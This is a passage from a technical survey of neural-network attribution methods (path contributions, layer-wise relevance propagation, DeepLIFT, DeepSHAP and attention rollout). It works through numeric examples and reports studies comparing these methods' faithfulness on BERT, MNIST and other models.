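*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) measures this kind of mismatch inside the layers of BERT. It first uses Integrated Gradients to divide the change in each attention head's output among the input tokens. It then divides the change in the layer's final output among the heads, multiplies the two sets of shares, and adds the products over the heads. The sum should approximate the result of applying Integrated Gradients to the whole layer.

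The composed shares for each output token always sum to 1 because the shares at both stages do, so checking completeness can't reveal a mismatch. The two lists of shares were instead compared directly on 1,700 sentences, using the Euclidean distance between them, which is 0 when they agree exactly. The average distance depended heavily on the baseline. The best composition for each baseline had an average distance of 0.214 when every token started from the output token's representation and 0.769 when the whole layer started from zero.

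Three differences contribute to this gap. The second stage integrates along its own straight line, as in the table above. Both stages reduce a change in a vector to its length, which discards the direction in which a head moves the output. The second stage also changes only the heads' outputs and holds the token's own residual stream fixed. This last difference may explain much of the baseline's effect. When every token starts from the output token's representation, that token's residual stream doesn't change, so holding it fixed omits nothing. With a baseline of zero, the residual stream carries part of the change, and the composition omits that part. The method is designed to diagnose agreement within a layer, and Suzuki and colleagues do not test how errors accumulate when layers are chained.

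### Complete Path Contribution

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by always integrating the whole product. Their path score is mathematically equivalent to the influence paths of 2020, but they use it to build a consistent set of scores at every level of detail. The contribution of any part of a network is the sum of the contributions of the paths that pass through it. Adding all the paths from one input gives Integrated Gradients, and adding all the paths through one neuron gives conductance. If an analyst divides a component's paths into groups, with each path in exactly one group, the groups' contributions add up to the component's. They call this hierarchical completeness.

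The contribution of a chosen part also takes little compute to calculate. At each point on the line, backpropagation runs with the gradients through the excluded neurons and edges set to zero. The forward pass is unchanged, so the method never puts the network into an artificial mixed state like those patching creates.

#### Finding the strongest paths

The difficult part is finding which of the many paths have large contributions. For the derivative at a single input, a small change to backpropagation is enough. Du and colleagues observe that the algorithm still works if addition and multiplication are replaced by other operations that obey the same basic algebraic rules. Taking the maximum instead of the sum at each node finds the path with the largest product of derivatives. If some derivatives are negative, the algorithm must use absolute values or also track the most negative product.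 Another choice of operations computes an entropy, which measures how widely the derivative is spread over the paths. Du and colleagues applied the maximum to BERT and found that the strongest path for subject–verb agreement usually ran through the keys of the subject tokens in the last layer's attention.

This shortcut doesn't work for integrated contributions, because the strongest path at one point on the line may be weak at another. Liu and colleagues instead use a search that extends partial paths from the input. For each point on the line, a preliminary backward pass finds the largest product, ignoring signs, of any continuation from each neuron. Combining these maxima with the product along a partial path gives an upper limit on the contribution of every path that extends it. The search always extends the partial path with the highest limit. Once a complete path's contribution is at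 least as large as every remaining limit, no unexamined path can have a larger one.

Because the limits ignore signs, the search doesn't discard two strong paths that cancel each other, as the backward search of Brunello and colleagues can. It found the 100,000 strongest paths among about 10²⁸ in a twelve-layer network in 11 minutes on a laptop. It isn't guaranteed to stay fast in deeper networks, and memory is a problem in wider ones. Storing the neuron-level derivatives between just one pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes.

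#### A neuron with cancelling paths

Liu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They looked for a "silent" neuron, one that is often active but sometimes contributes little. One neuron in the first hidden layer was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3. Its conductance could not show whether its downstream paths were all weak or cancelled each other out.

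The neuron has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to each logit, and for the logit for 3, their positive and negative contributions cancelled. The positive and negative contributions were each about as large as for the logits for 8 and 9, where the neuron had a clear net effect. The cancellation was much less visible at the level of the neurons in the next layer, since most of their net contributions to a given logit had the same sign.

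The pattern was common in the network. Across all first-layer neurons, the ratio of gross to net contribution was roughly three times as high for full paths as for the edges into the next layer. Some increase was expected, because splitting a sum into finer parts cannot reduce the combined size of the parts. The size of the increase is still informative, and it was nearly the same in networks trained from three different random initializations.

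They also checked the scores against interventions. For the neuron's 100 strongest paths, they measured the effect of path patching while setting random selections of the other first-layer neurons to baseline. The path contributions stayed close to the measured effects, with a gap much smaller than many of the differences between selections. They then patched all the positive paths together, and likewise all the negative paths, for every combination of digit and logit. The effects closely matched the summed contributions. This is good evidence of faithfulness, but it comes from the paths of a single neuron in a small network without attention.

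#### A model of the retina

The second main case is a convolutional network trained to predict how ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain, respond to natural films in a mouse retina. The model has two hidden layers with 16 channels each, and Liu and colleagues treat each channel as a type of cell. Each ganglion cell's predicted response therefore has 16 × 16 = 256 paths, whose contributions change from moment to moment.

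Many of these contributions rise and fall together. Liu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. The first four patterns accounted for 88% of the variance in the path contributions for one ganglion cell, and a median of 82% across all 36 recorded cells. In that one cell, each pattern combined excitatory and inhibitory paths, and some inhibitory paths became active just as the excitatory ones peaked. This suggests that inhibition shapes the timing of the response rather than only lowering it throughout.

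These patterns explain the model, which describes the retina only moderately well. Its predictions for the cell in the main example had a correlation of 0.57 with the recorded firing rate. A second model trained from a different random starting point gave very similar patterns, so the patterns are unlikely to be an accident of training.

### Baselines and integration routes

A path contribution explains a change from a particular baseline. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis of the silent neuron with grey, white and average images as the baseline instead of a black one. The rankings of the strongest paths mostly overlapped by more than 80%, and the cancellation remained. But on a few images, nearly all the path contributions changed sign. The neuron was weakly active on these images, with an activation between its values on the two baselines. Its activation therefore rose from one baseline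 and fell from the other, so each set of signs was correct for its own baseline.

The attribution also depends on the route from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues note that any route along which the inputs move steadily from baseline to their actual values gives a complete attribution. Moving the inputs one at a time, for instance, gives the credits from a single order in the Shapley calculation. The straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, which is a good reason to choose it when nothing is known about how the inputs depend on each other.

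*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) considers inputs that depend on each other, such as the activity of a gene and of another gene that regulates it. It adds edges between the inputs and applies the chain rule to the larger graph. Suppose a network's output is simply x2, which rises from 0 to 1, and a separate model attributes 0.8 of this rise to x1. Ordinary Integrated Gradients gives x2 the full credit of 1, while the causal version gives 0.8 to x1 and 0.2 to x2. The network never uses x1, so the causal attribution describes the network together with the outside world and would be misleading as an explanation of the network alone.

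A straight line can also pass through inputs that the network was never trained to handle. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports this problem in large language models when the line starts from embeddings of zero. The attribution was then concentrated overwhelmingly on the first few tokens, because models tend to direct attention there when little else is informative. Integrating along the line gave worse explanations than the gradient at the actual input and took much more computation. The attributions were still complete, because completeness does not require the network to behave sensibly along the line.

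*IG-Lens* (2026) avoids rerunning the transformer on artificial inputs. It takes the residual stream at one position after each layer of an ordinary run and integrates only the final normalisation and unembedding along the segment between each pair of successive states. The contributions sum exactly to the change in the predicted token's probability from the baseline. Each layer's total is the probability read from the stream at the end of its segment minus the probability at the start. The method can therefore show which layer the probability rose at, but not which earlier tokens or heads caused it to rise.

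## Passing shares of the output backwards: DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and Shapley values

Path contributions follow a change forwards from a baseline in many small steps. Another family of methods works backwards from the output of a single run. These methods divide the output among the nodes that feed it, then divide each node's share among the nodes below it, and so on down to the input. This takes one backward pass, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient calculations for Integrated Gradients. The results are shares of the output, so they depend on the rule for dividing each node's share.

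### Relevance propagation

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. Each node holds an amount of relevance, R, and passes it down in proportion to what each lower node contributed. If z_j is the value of node j before its nonlinear function, and node i contributes a_i·w_ij to it, the basic rule is

R_i = Σ (over nodes j fed by i) (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · R_j

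A function with only one input, such as a ReLU, passes its relevance straight through. Take a network with a single unit:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1)

At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the terms inside the ReLU are 3, −1 and −1, so y = 1 and the output starts with a relevance of 1. The rule gives 3 to x1, −1 to x2 and −1 to the constant term, or bias. If x1 were itself a hidden unit, the next step would divide its 3 among its own inputs.

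If every node passes on exactly the relevance it receives, every layer has the same total relevance, so the input scores add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey derive completeness from layer-wise conservation this way. In the example, however, the two input scores add up to 2, because −1 of the relevance stays with the bias. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) count this relevance as preserved, since a bias is equivalent to an extra input that always equals 1.

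Dividing by z_j can produce very large scores. If contributions of 100 and −99 sum to 1, a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 100 and −99. Implementations usually add a small number to the denominator, which prevents division by zero but absorbs a little relevance.

### DeepLIFT's multipliers

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, divide the output's change from a baseline instead of its value. Their method, DeepLIFT, gives each edge a multiplier, which is the contribution of a change in one node to a change in the next, divided by the change in the first node. Multipliers follow a chain rule:

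m(x → y) = Σ (over hidden units h) m(x → h) · m(h → y)

Ancona and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT sums the products of multipliers along all paths, as the chain rule does with derivatives. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. For a function of one input, the "Rescale" rule sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in input.

In the example, let both inputs start from 0. The sum inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 1, while y rises from 0 to 1, so the ReLU's multiplier is ½. The multipliers from x1 and x2 to y are therefore ½ and −½. Multiplying them by the inputs' changes of 3 and 1 gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the change of 1 in y. The bias contributes nothing because it does not change.

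Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that the basic LRP rule gives the gradient times the input in networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores in a ReLU network if there are no biases and the baseline is zero.

### Many splits with the same total

Conservation fixes the total relevance passed back, but not how it is split among the inputs. One popular variant of LRP treats positive and negative contributions separately, passing α times the relevance to the positive ones and −β times the relevance to the negative ones, with α − β = 1. The table shows several rules applied to the example.

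| Rule | x1 | x2 | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

All four rows are complete if we count the bias. Resetting x1 to 0 lowers y by 1 and resetting x2 to 0 raises it by 1, so the effects are 1 and −1, but no row gives both values. The rule with β = 0 gives x2 no relevance, although x2 halves the output. In deep networks, the products of rules like this also converge to nearly the same pattern whatever the output, as the next section explains.

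### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different scores to networks that always produce the same output. For non-negative inputs, their example compares the network above with

y = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2)

Here the inner ReLU's output rises from 0 to 2 as x1 rises from 0 to 3, so its multiplier is ⅔. The outer ReLU's multiplier is 1. DeepLIFT now gives 2 to x1 and −1 to x2, instead of 1.5 and −0.5.

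They blame the chain rule, which they say does not hold in general for finite differences. As earlier examples showed, it holds in a single chain but can fail where changes merge. In the first network, half of the rise in the ReLU's input only brings the sum up to zero, so Rescale reduces both inputs' contributions. In the second, the threshold applies to x1 alone, so only x1's contribution shrinks.

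The basic LRP rule passes this particular test if the biases keep their share. It gives 3 and −1 on both networks, because it equals gradient times input here and equivalent functions have equal gradients. Other variants fail. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) adds two neurons to a layer of an image classifier without changing the function it computes. Under the rule with β = 0, nearly all the relevance then moves to parts of the image that cannot affect the output. To see how this can happen, suppose the useful contributions to a unit add up to 1, and two new neurons that take input from an irrelevant region contribute 99 and −99. The new contributions cancel, but a rule that ignores negative contributions gives 99% of the relevance to the irrelevant region.

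A common remedy is to rewrite networks into a standard form before explaining them, such as by merging a normalisation layer into the convolution before it. This works for many image classifiers, but *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that it does not fix the products and softmaxes in attention. The paper also found that giving equivalent networks equal scores is not enough. On a small attention network trained on handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients gave identical scores to two equivalent versions, but these scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effects of removing single pixels.

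The objection is more serious for some purposes than for others. Someone studying how a particular network computes its answer will want scores that depend on its hidden units. But it is hard to justify a change in an input's total score when the function stays the same.

### Dividing a product

Attention multiplies weights by value vectors, and many recurrent networks multiply signals by "gates" that control how much passes through. The basic rule covers sums, so products need a separate rule. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while one entry of a value vector rises from 0 to 10, so that their product rises from 0 to 6.

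| Rule | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the value | 0 | 6 |
| Equal split | 3 | 3 |
| Split of the change | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, trace the first rule to earlier work on recurrent networks, where it gives everything to the signal and nothing to the gate. AttnLRP uses the equal split. The third rule comes from Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, a version of DeepLIFT for an image classifier described below. For a product a·b with baselines a⁰ and b⁰, it gives

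share of a = b⁰·Δa + ½·Δa·Δb

and the matching expression for b. This is the Shapley value of the product, so it is also the average of the pure and natural indirect effects. Moving the attention weight alone from baseline changes nothing, while resetting it alone afterwards loses 1, which averages to 0.5.

With three factors, splitting the product equally at each multiplication gives shares that depend on the order of multiplication. In an example from You et al., computing 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4 gives shares of 6, 6 and 12, while 2 × (3 × 4) gives 12, 6 and 6, even though resetting any factor to zero loses the whole 24. Kakati and Puhan avoid this by dividing each term among the factors that change in it, so three factors starting from zero each get a third, here 8.

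You and colleagues also tested whether AttnLRP's scores depend on the order of multiplication in a network. An attention layer without a softmax can multiply its query, key and value matrices in either order and get the same output. The researchers built both versions with the same weights. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, and neither set had a correlation above 0.08 with the effects of removing pixels.

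### Why normalisation and softmax break conservation

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treats gradient times input as a relevance rule and finds that it does not conserve relevance in two parts of a transformer.

Layer normalisation is the simpler case. It turns the vector (3, 1) into (1, −1) by subtracting the mean of 2 and dividing by the standard deviation of 1. Doubling the vector to (6, 2) gives (1, −1) again. Summed over a vector, gradient times input measures how fast the output changes as the whole vector grows, which here is zero. If the network's output is 5 times the first normalised entry, a relevance of 5 enters the normalisation from above and none comes out below. In general, with a small constant ε added to the variance to avoid division by zero, Ali and colleagues show that

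relevance below = ε / (ε + variance) × relevance above

For a product a·b, gradient times input assigns a·b to each factor, twice the product in total. This double counting arises in attention heads because the tokens affect both the attention weights and the vectors those weights average. Ali and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the error depends on how strongly the matching scores covary with the token vectors.

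The softmax is also difficult to handle because it outputs equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. A rule that divides the output in proportion to the inputs cannot assign shares in that case.

### Fixing the attention weights or explaining them

Ali and colleagues solve this with a frozen linearisation. They treat each attention weight and each normalisation factor as a constant, which makes both steps linear, and then apply the basic rule. To implement this, they block the gradient through these quantities and compute gradient times input, so the method is at least as fast as before.

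In the normalisation example, freezing the standard deviation at 1 gives shares of 7.5 and −2.5, which correctly add up to 5. But the shares still do not predict the effect of resetting an entry to 0. Resetting the second entry turns (3, 1) into (3, 0), which also normalises to (1, −1), so the output does not change, even though that entry's share is −2.5. Freezing the attention weights has a similar drawback, because the explanation then omits the queries and keys that determined where the head attended.

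Achtibat and colleagues therefore pass relevance through the attention weights too. They divide products equally and approximate the softmax by its slope at the actual input. If s_i is the i-th attention weight and z_i the score that produced it, the rule is

relevance of z_i = z_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ R_j)

For scores of 1 and 0, the attention weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1, the softmax rule of Achtibat and colleagues passes only 0.27 down to the scores and leaves the other 0.73 in what they treat as a hidden bias. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the attention weights, but the rule then gives the scores relevances of 2.96 and −2.69. The total is still 0.27, but the individual relevances depend heavily on a constant that has no effect on the softmax output.

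You et al. compared the two approaches on BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. They measured the correlation between each method's scores and the effects of removing each word on its own. They also removed words cumulatively, starting once from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two curves, which is larger when the method ranks the words better.

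| Method | Correlation, short reviews | Gap, short reviews | Correlation, long reviews | Gap, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Measured single-word effects | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Holding the attention weights fixed predicted single-word effects much better on short reviews, although it ignores part of the computation. The gain came mostly from the middle and later layers, where You and colleagues think the softmax approximation is least accurate. On long reviews, the two methods were almost equal. The last row is also a reason to interpret the tests cautiously. A ranking by the measured effects of single words did worse at cumulative removal than either relevance method, probably because removing many words introduces interactions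 that single removals miss.

Later work has extended the rules to more of the network. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier versions for transformers lost relevance because they ignored the positional encoding, which represents each token's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary operations instead of whole layers, so a new architecture needs no new rules if the method already covers its operations. These changes make conservation easier to maintain, but one must still choose how to split relevance at each operation.

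### Passing Shapley values backwards

Shapley values usually take far too long to compute for a whole network but are easy to compute for one small operation. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022) credits Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee with combining Shapley values and DeepLIFT into DeepSHAP in 2017. According to *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025), DeepSHAP turns the Shapley values of each step into DeepLIFT multipliers and chains them back to the input, with the average training input as the baseline. In 2022 Hugh Chen, Lundberg and Lee generalised DeepSHAP to a series of different models, such as a neural network whose outputs feed a set of decision trees.

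The result need not be the Shapley values of the whole network. Shrikumar and colleagues give a network that computes the smaller of two inputs:

h = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = x1 − h

Let h = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = x1 − h. If x1 goes from 0 to 3 and x2 from 0 to 1, then h goes from 0 to 2 and y from 0 to 1. The subtractions are linear and the ReLU has one input, so DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules give the exact Shapley values at every step. The ReLU's multiplier is 1, so the change in h is attributed as 3 to x1 and −1 to x2. Since h is subtracted from x1 to give y, DeepLIFT's totals for y are 3 − 3 = 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. But y stays at 0 unless both inputs change, so the Shapley values of the whole network are ½ each.

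The local calculation goes wrong because it uses only the values 0 and 2 for h. When x1 is present and x2 is absent, h is 3. The calculation leaves out that state, and with it an interaction between the inputs that arises inside the ReLU.

Local Shapley values compose exactly in linear networks. The composition is also exact if each input passes through at most one hidden unit of its own, these units meet in a single layer of nonlinear functions, and the output is a weighted sum of those functions. Each hidden unit is at its baseline exactly when its input is, so the local and global calculations cover the same combinations. The composition is exact for a single product of two linear functions too, because both calculations divide the interaction between each pair of inputs equally. The two calculations are not guaranteed to agree when there are further layers of interactions.

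The attributions therefore depend on what counts as one step. If we treat ReLU(x1 − x2) as a single function of two inputs, its Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5, and the totals become the correct ½ and ½. DeepLIFT's "RevealCancel" rule does nearly this. It separates a unit's positive and negative contributions into two groups, computes a Shapley value for each group, and divides each value among the group's members. The rule is exact here because each group has one member, but it misses interactions within larger groups.

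Shrikumar and colleagues tested the Rescale and RevealCancel rules on simulated DNA, where a network had to detect when two short patterns were both present. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale sometimes gave one of the patterns no positive credit. Using RevealCancel in the last hidden layer corrected this, but using it throughout the network made the scores noisier, perhaps because the rule gives credit to weak inputs that never activate a unit.

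### Backward attribution as a game between two players

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) also uses game theory, but its players are two opponents who guide a path from the output down to the input, rather than the inputs themselves as in Shapley's game. Each input's score is the amount of weight that reaches it.

In the first version, the next node is random, with probability proportional to the size of its connecting weight, and the stake is multiplied by the sum of those sizes. Crossing a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. At each ReLU, the player whose turn it is may stop; stopping corresponds to an inactive unit. The running example with k = 0 has no ReLUs, so nobody stops. The weights into y are 3 and 4, so the stake becomes 7. The path goes through h1 with probability 3/7, where the stake doubles, and through h2 with probability 4/7, where the turn changes. The first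 player's expected stake at x is 7 × 3/7 × 2 = 6, and the opponent's is 7 × 4/7 × 1 = 4. The difference between them, 2, is the derivative.

A second version lets the players choose the route but rewards them for spreading their choices. In ReLU networks, its equilibrium reproduces all the LRP rules with parameters α and β. This puts gradients and relevance rules in one framework and suggests new variants, such as ones that avoid units whose activations are very sensitive to input noise. On a vision transformer, one variant placed relevance on the right part of an image more reliably than any other method tested.

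The framework doesn't establish which rule best predicts the effects of interventions. In attention layers, it also holds the observed attention weights fixed, as Ali and colleagues do, and follows paths only through the values.

### Conserving a total and measuring an effect

MambaLIFT is a good test of how much conservation can tell us, because Kakati and Puhan checked conservation thoroughly. They applied the method to VMamba, an image classifier that scans an image in four directions and carries a running state from one position to the next. At 138 points in the smaller of two models, the relevance summed to the output's change from baseline with a relative error below 10⁻¹⁴. They nevertheless call completeness "an accounting property" that does not by itself imply faithfulness.

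Their checks support this. When they deliberately introduced an error into one derivative, conservation still held, and only a comparison with the gradient for tiny changes detected the mistake. Several ways of passing relevance through the running state were also exactly complete, but the map from one of them had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the main version. Changing the baseline from the average colour to black lowered the rank correlation to 0.11.

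MambaLIFT ranked pixels better than Integrated Gradients, and slightly better than an LRP method for the same type of network, in a test that compared replacing the highest-ranked pixels first with replacing the lowest-ranked first. The replacements were average-coloured patches. With blurred replacements, most of MambaLIFT's lead over the LRP method disappeared.

Its scores for internal mechanisms were much less successful. Kakati and Puhan reset one mechanism in one block to its baseline value, left the other computations unchanged, and compared the fall in the output with the mechanism's relevance. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the content entering the running state, 0.24 for the whole scanning branch and −0.11 for memory carried between positions. Across the whole model, memory's exact share of the output's change from baseline was 30%, which would predict a fall in the output when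 memory was removed, but removing it raised the output by 29% of that change.

A mechanism's share of the output differs from the effect of resetting it, even if the calculation is perfect. Resetting measures a natural indirect effect, which includes the mechanism's whole interaction with everything else, while a share includes only part of that interaction. The effect of resetting the whole scanning branch also differed by 0.54–0.93 logits from the sum of the effects of resetting its parts. When Kakati and Puhan chose a baseline almost identical to the input and used the plain linear rule for convolutions, relevance and measured effects agreed to within 0.14%, as expected for such a small change.

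## Attention rollout: multiplying attention matrices

Relevance rules have to calculate how each node's share divides among the nodes below it. In a transformer, the attention weights already look like such shares, since they are positive and sum to one at each position. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices across layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches a later position. It needs only one forward pass and no gradients, but it ignores most of what the network computes.

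### The algorithm

Abnar and Zuidema start by averaging the attention matrices of all the heads in a layer. In the averaged matrix A, the entry in row i and column j is the weight that position i gives to position j. They then mix A half-and-half with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection, and multiply the results through all L layers:

Ã = ½A + ½I

R = Ã_L · … · Ã_2 · Ã_1

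Row i of R contains the input tokens' scores for position i in the top layer. In a classifier, the relevant row usually belongs to the CLS token, a special token whose final vector the model uses to predict the class. Multiplying a single head's attention matrix by the rollout of the layers below it gives the input tokens' scores for that head.

The identity matrix comes from a simplified equation for the attention block. If the rows of V are the vectors in the residual stream and the block adds AV to them, the new vectors are V + AV = (I + A)V. Each row of I + A sums to 2, so halving the matrix makes the rows sum to 1 again.

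Matrix multiplication sums the products of weights along each path, so rollout is a path rule with attention weights in place of path coefficients. Suppose that in both layers of a two-layer model, the CLS token gives weight 0.6 to a word and 0.4 to itself, while the word attends only to itself. After mixing, the CLS token keeps 0.7 of its own vector at each layer and takes 0.3 from the word. Information from the word can reach the final CLS vector by two paths. It can move to the CLS token in the first layer and stay there, which contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, or stay at the word's position in the first layer and move in the second, which contributes 1 × 0.3 = 0.30. The word's rollout score is the sum of these contributions, 0.51.

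### What the weights leave out

This calculation would be exact if the attention weights were fixed and each layer replaced every vector with the average of that vector and the attention-weighted average of all the vectors. The final vectors would then equal R times the input vectors. Real transformers differ from this in several ways.

The value vectors that a head averages can differ greatly in length. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. Rollout ranks the first token far above the second. A later section covers scores that include the value vectors.

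Attention weights are also never negative, so when one path supports an answer and another opposes it, rollout adds their strengths instead of letting them cancel. Averaging the heads is a problem too, because it gives a head that strongly affects the answer the same weight as one that barely affects it.

Rollout omits the MLPs and the normalisation steps. An MLP cannot bring in information from a new token, but it can amplify or erase what a token has already contributed. Rollout also treats the attention weights as fixed, so like other frozen linearisations, it misses any effect a token has by changing those weights.

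Rollout also assumes a weight of ½ for the residual connection. This would be right if the attention output were as large as the residual stream it is added to, but the ratio of their sizes varies between layers and positions. In the search for influential paths in BERT described earlier, about three quarters of the chosen nodes were skip connections, which suggests that ½ may be too low for that model. However, that search selected only strong paths and did not measure the average weight.

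Finally, each row of R sums to one, and its scores do not depend on which output the analyst wants to explain. Rescaling path coefficients to sum to one, as in the section on linear systems, loses the size and sign of the effect. At best, R gives each input token's share in a vector, not its effect on a logit.

### Agreement with ablation and with gradients

Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer. They trained it to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. They compared the scores for the CLS token on 2,000 sentences with two references: the effect of replacing each word with an unknown-word marker and the gradient with respect to each word. The table gives the average rank correlations.

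| Score | With word replacement | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout through all six layers | 0.71 | 0.54 |

Rollout agrees with the measured effects much better than the last layer's attention, but barely better than the first layer's. The first layer attends to words that no earlier layer has mixed, so its weights need no composition. Raw attention is still unreliable in general, since its correlation with word replacement fell to −0.11 in the third layer.

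The results were much weaker when DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, classified the sentiment of film reviews. Rollout had a correlation of 0.13 with the gradients on 100 examples, against 0.09 for the last layer's raw attention. Gradients are themselves an explanation with known failures, so a low correlation shows that the two methods disagree but not which of them is wrong.

Pascual and colleagues measured how quickly mixing makes raw attention misleading. They ran BERT on 1,800 examples and measured contributions to each head's output by the size of its derivative, first with respect to the vectors entering the head and then with respect to the original tokens. Attention closely matched the contributions of the entering vectors. Its correlation with the contributions of the original tokens was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last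 four.

Some heads, for example, attend mainly to SEP, a token that marks the end of a passage. By the middle layers, the SEP vector contains context from the whole text, so these heads draw on many words indirectly, which raw attention doesn't show. Similarly, BERT's early heads attend mostly to preceding words and its later heads mostly to following ones. But contributions in the later layers are split much more evenly between preceding and following words when traced back to the input, because the vectors of the following words already contain earlier context.

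These results are a good argument for composing attention across layers, but they do not show that rollout composes it correctly. Pascual and colleagues did not test rollout, and they note that it leaves out the feed-forward networks (MLPs).

### What long products do

Multiplying many matrices of this kind tends to make all their rows alike. Suppose there are two tokens, and both give an attention weight of 0.6 to the first token and 0.4 to the second. Mixing with the identity gives

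A = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.3, 0.7]]

Using this matrix at every layer produces the following rollouts.

| Layers | Scores for position 1 | Scores for position 2 | Gap between rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.525, 0.475) | 0.125 |
| 10 | (0.6004, 0.3996) | (0.5994, 0.4006) | 0.001 |

The gap between the two rows halves at each layer, and both rows approach (0.6, 0.4). This happens because each new row is a weighted average of the rows from the layer below, so the new rows are closer together than the old ones.

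The Dobrushin coefficient measures how different the rows of such a matrix P are:

κ(P) = ½ · max (over pairs of rows i and k) Σ_j |P_ij − P_kj|

The coefficient is 0 if all the rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no weight in common. For A, it is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The coefficient of a product is never larger than the product of the coefficients, so the product of ten layers with coefficients of 0.5 has a coefficient of at most 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

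Once all rows of the rollout matrix are identical, the matrix has rank one and gives every position the same explanation. Later layers can no longer change it. Each row of a later Ã sums to one, so multiplying Ã by a matrix whose rows are all (0.6, 0.4) gives rows of (0.6, 0.4) again, whatever the later layer attends to. This is a serious defect in an explanation, since the later layers may determine the answer.

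The speed of the collapse depends heavily on the assumed residual weight. If all positions attend in the same way, their rows differ only through the identity matrix, whose coefficient after L layers is the residual weight raised to the power L. After 24 layers, this coefficient is about 0.00000006 with a residual weight of 0.5 and about 0.08 with a weight of 0.9, more than a million times larger.

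### Two studies of trained networks

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured the collapse in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 variables, mostly blood measurements, with one token per variable. They proved that, for d tokens, the summed absolute difference between any row of a rollout and the average row is at most 2κ(d − 1)/d, so the rows must be nearly identical when the coefficient κ is close to zero.

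The coefficient of the rollout, averaged over the test set, fell from 0.17 in a three-layer network to 0.0000015 in a twenty-layer one. It roughly halved with each added layer, close to the rate that the identity matrix alone would produce if every token attended in the same way. The deeper networks' rollouts had therefore lost almost all the differences between positions, but prediction accuracy hardly changed with depth.

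A collapsed rollout still contains one row of scores, shared by all positions. This row was clearly uneven in trained networks and nearly uniform in randomly initialised ones. Biccari and colleagues compared its ranking of the variables with that of expected gradients, a method similar to Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The rank correlation across all 72 variables was close to zero, but the six highest-ranked variables overlapped by 50–78% on average, depending on depth, compared with 8% expected by chance. They present rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not as an explanation of the prediction, and the evidence supports that restriction.

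Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, examined the bound that the first study used for each layer:

κ(½A + ½I) ≤ ½ + ½κ(A)

The bound can be far too high. If two tokens each attend only to the other, their attention rows don't overlap, so κ(A) = 1 and the bound is 1. But mixing with the identity gives both tokens the row (½, ½), so the true coefficient is 0 and the two positions are indistinguishable in rollout after a single layer. In a network where the attention output was half as large as the stream, the tokens' vectors x and y would become x + ½y and y + ½x, which are still different.

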